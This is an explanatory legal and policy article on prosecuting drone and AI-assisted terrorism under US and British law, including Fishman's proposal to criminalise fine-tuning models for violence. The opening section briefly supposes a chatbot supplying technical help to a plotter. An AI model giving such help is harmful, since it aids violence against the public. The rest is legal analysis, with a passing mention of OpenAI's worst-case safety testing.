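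Police can act earlier on a conspiracy than on an attempt, because the crime consists mainly of the agreement. Prosecutors could therefore charge the alleged White House plotters although nobody had reached Washington. A lone plotter cannot be charged with conspiracy, and American federal courts do not count an agreement made only with undercover agents. This helps explain why prosecutors charged Philippi and Ferdaus with attempts, and why agents in such operations often wait until the last moment. An AI model cannot be a conspirator either, so a plotter who gets the same technical help from a chatbot instead of an accomplice avoids a conspiracy charge.

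There are two kinds of material support law. One punishes anybody who provides money, weapons, training or other help knowing that it will aid a listed terrorist crime, whatever group is involved. The men in the White House case are charged under this kind, which carries a maximum of 15 years, and the indictment lists drones among the support they allegedly conspired to provide. The other kind punishes help to foreign organisations formally designated by the government, such as al-Qaeda or Islamic State, even if the help has no connection to a particular attack.

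American federal law has no general offence of preparing terrorism. Britain has had one since 2006, with a maximum sentence of life, and it covers any conduct by a person who intends to commit terrorism or help someone else do so. In 2023 a jury in Birmingham convicted the student Mohamad Al-Bared of this offence. He apparently meant his drone for Islamic State to use abroad, so prosecutors did not have to show that he had chosen a target in Britain.

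### A drone without a weapon

Police who find an unarmed drone with recognition software in a house have little reason to suspect a weapon. If they find no explosives or threatening messages, none of the offences in the table clearly applies.

British prosecutors can also charge a suspect with possessing an article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that it is for terrorism. This has been a crime since 2000, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. The courts have required a direct connection between the article and a terrorist act. A drone would probably not meet that test without other evidence, such as bomb-making notes found beside it.

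The missing evidence usually comes from the suspect's digital records, as it did in Al-Bared's trial. He told the jury that he had built the drone for his own research, and the drone alone was consistent with both his account and the prosecution's. Prosecutors answered with his digital records, which included an application form for joining Islamic State.

Legislators could close part of the gap without waiting for the Security Council by banning people from building armed drones as well as from flying them. This would let police act before a launch and would affect few innocent people. Extending the ban to unarmed drones that find and approach people would be much harder to justify, because it would cover sports cameras, search-and-rescue projects and a good deal of university robotics. Police would have to judge which builders were telling the truth about their purpose.

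The law therefore leaves this gap for unarmed drones partly on purpose, to avoid punishing people for owning ordinary things. Officers who remain suspicious can ask a judge for a warrant to examine the owner's devices, or check whether a shop has reported the same person for trying to buy restricted chemicals. If they find nothing, they have to give the drone back.

### Fishman's fine-tuning proposal

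Fishman wants American criminal law to deal with the software directly. The proposal concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples so that it does a particular job better. Fishman asks Congress to provide that:

- deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence constitutes premeditation;
- doing so on behalf of a designated foreign terrorist organisation constitutes material support;
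- using models to target people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, can lead to hate-crime charges and longer sentences.

Developers of the original models would not become more liable. Fishman argues that courts might reach similar results case by case, but that Congress should settle the matter in advance.

The provision on premeditation would have less effect than it seems to. Premeditation is part of the definition of first-degree murder, so it matters mainly after somebody has died. The provision would not by itself let police arrest someone who had only fine-tuned a model. Even without it, a jury would have little trouble finding that someone who spent weeks preparing software to kill people had planned the killing.

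It would also need careful wording, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that jurors may not be told to presume a defendant's intent, which the prosecution must prove. Congress could allow jurors to treat fine-tuning as evidence of planning without requiring them to. It could instead add the conduct to the federal definition of first-degree murder, which already names killing by poison and lying in wait. Either way, the change would apply only to the small share of murders that are federal crimes, unless states copied it.

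Federal law already covers much of what the material-support provision would add. It bans giving designated groups "expert advice or assistance", and in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the ban even for people who wanted to teach such groups peaceful ways to settle disputes. An American who trained Boko Haram's commanders to use AI would very probably be breaking it now. A new clause would remove doubt about whether a fine-tuned model counts as support, which could make prosecutors more willing to bring a case. But it would not apply to a white supremacist like Philippi, who had no designated foreign group behind him, or to someone inspired by Islamic State who acts alone.

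The provision on hate crimes fits the technology best. Fishman expects some terrorists to want software that separates people by skin tone, clothing or gender. Federal law already punishes violence motivated by race or religion, but motive is often hard to prove. If investigators recovered a model trained to pick out members of one group, along with its training images, they would have unusually direct evidence of motive.

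#### Speech, proof and surveillance

Civil libertarians could object that fine-tuning a model is expression. An American appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a defendant would probably argue that it protects a model's parameters too. The Constitution does not protect speech that is part of committing a crime, so a law limited to people who intend an attack would probably survive a court challenge. A law based on what the model could do would put researchers at risk of prosecution, such as the OpenAI staff who ran the worst-case test of gpt-oss. The phrase "facilitate violence" could also cover the makers of a war game or a company with a military contract, unless Congress exempted them.

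Prosecutors would find it hard to prove the purpose of fine-tuning in the cases that matter most, because a model that recognises cars looks the same whatever its owner intends. They would need messages, notes or a weapon, and with those they could usually charge an existing offence. The new law would also not cover attackers who use freely available models, which already recognise people and vehicles without fine-tuning.

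Enforcing the law before an attack raises a surveillance problem. A person can fine-tune a small perception model on a home computer without any company knowing. To find such people, the government would have to monitor private computers or require websites to report who downloads ordinary software, and nearly everyone it watched would be a student, an engineer or a hobbyist. Fishman's essay does not propose this. It recommends monitoring by hosting companies, which would miss anyone working at home.

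The law would be much less intrusive if police used it only after a tip from a relative or an informant had given them grounds to search a suspect's computer. It would then help prosecutors choose and prove charges, but would not help police find suspects. None of the seven known plots is reported to have involved a fine-tuned model, so the law would not have changed the outcome of any of them.
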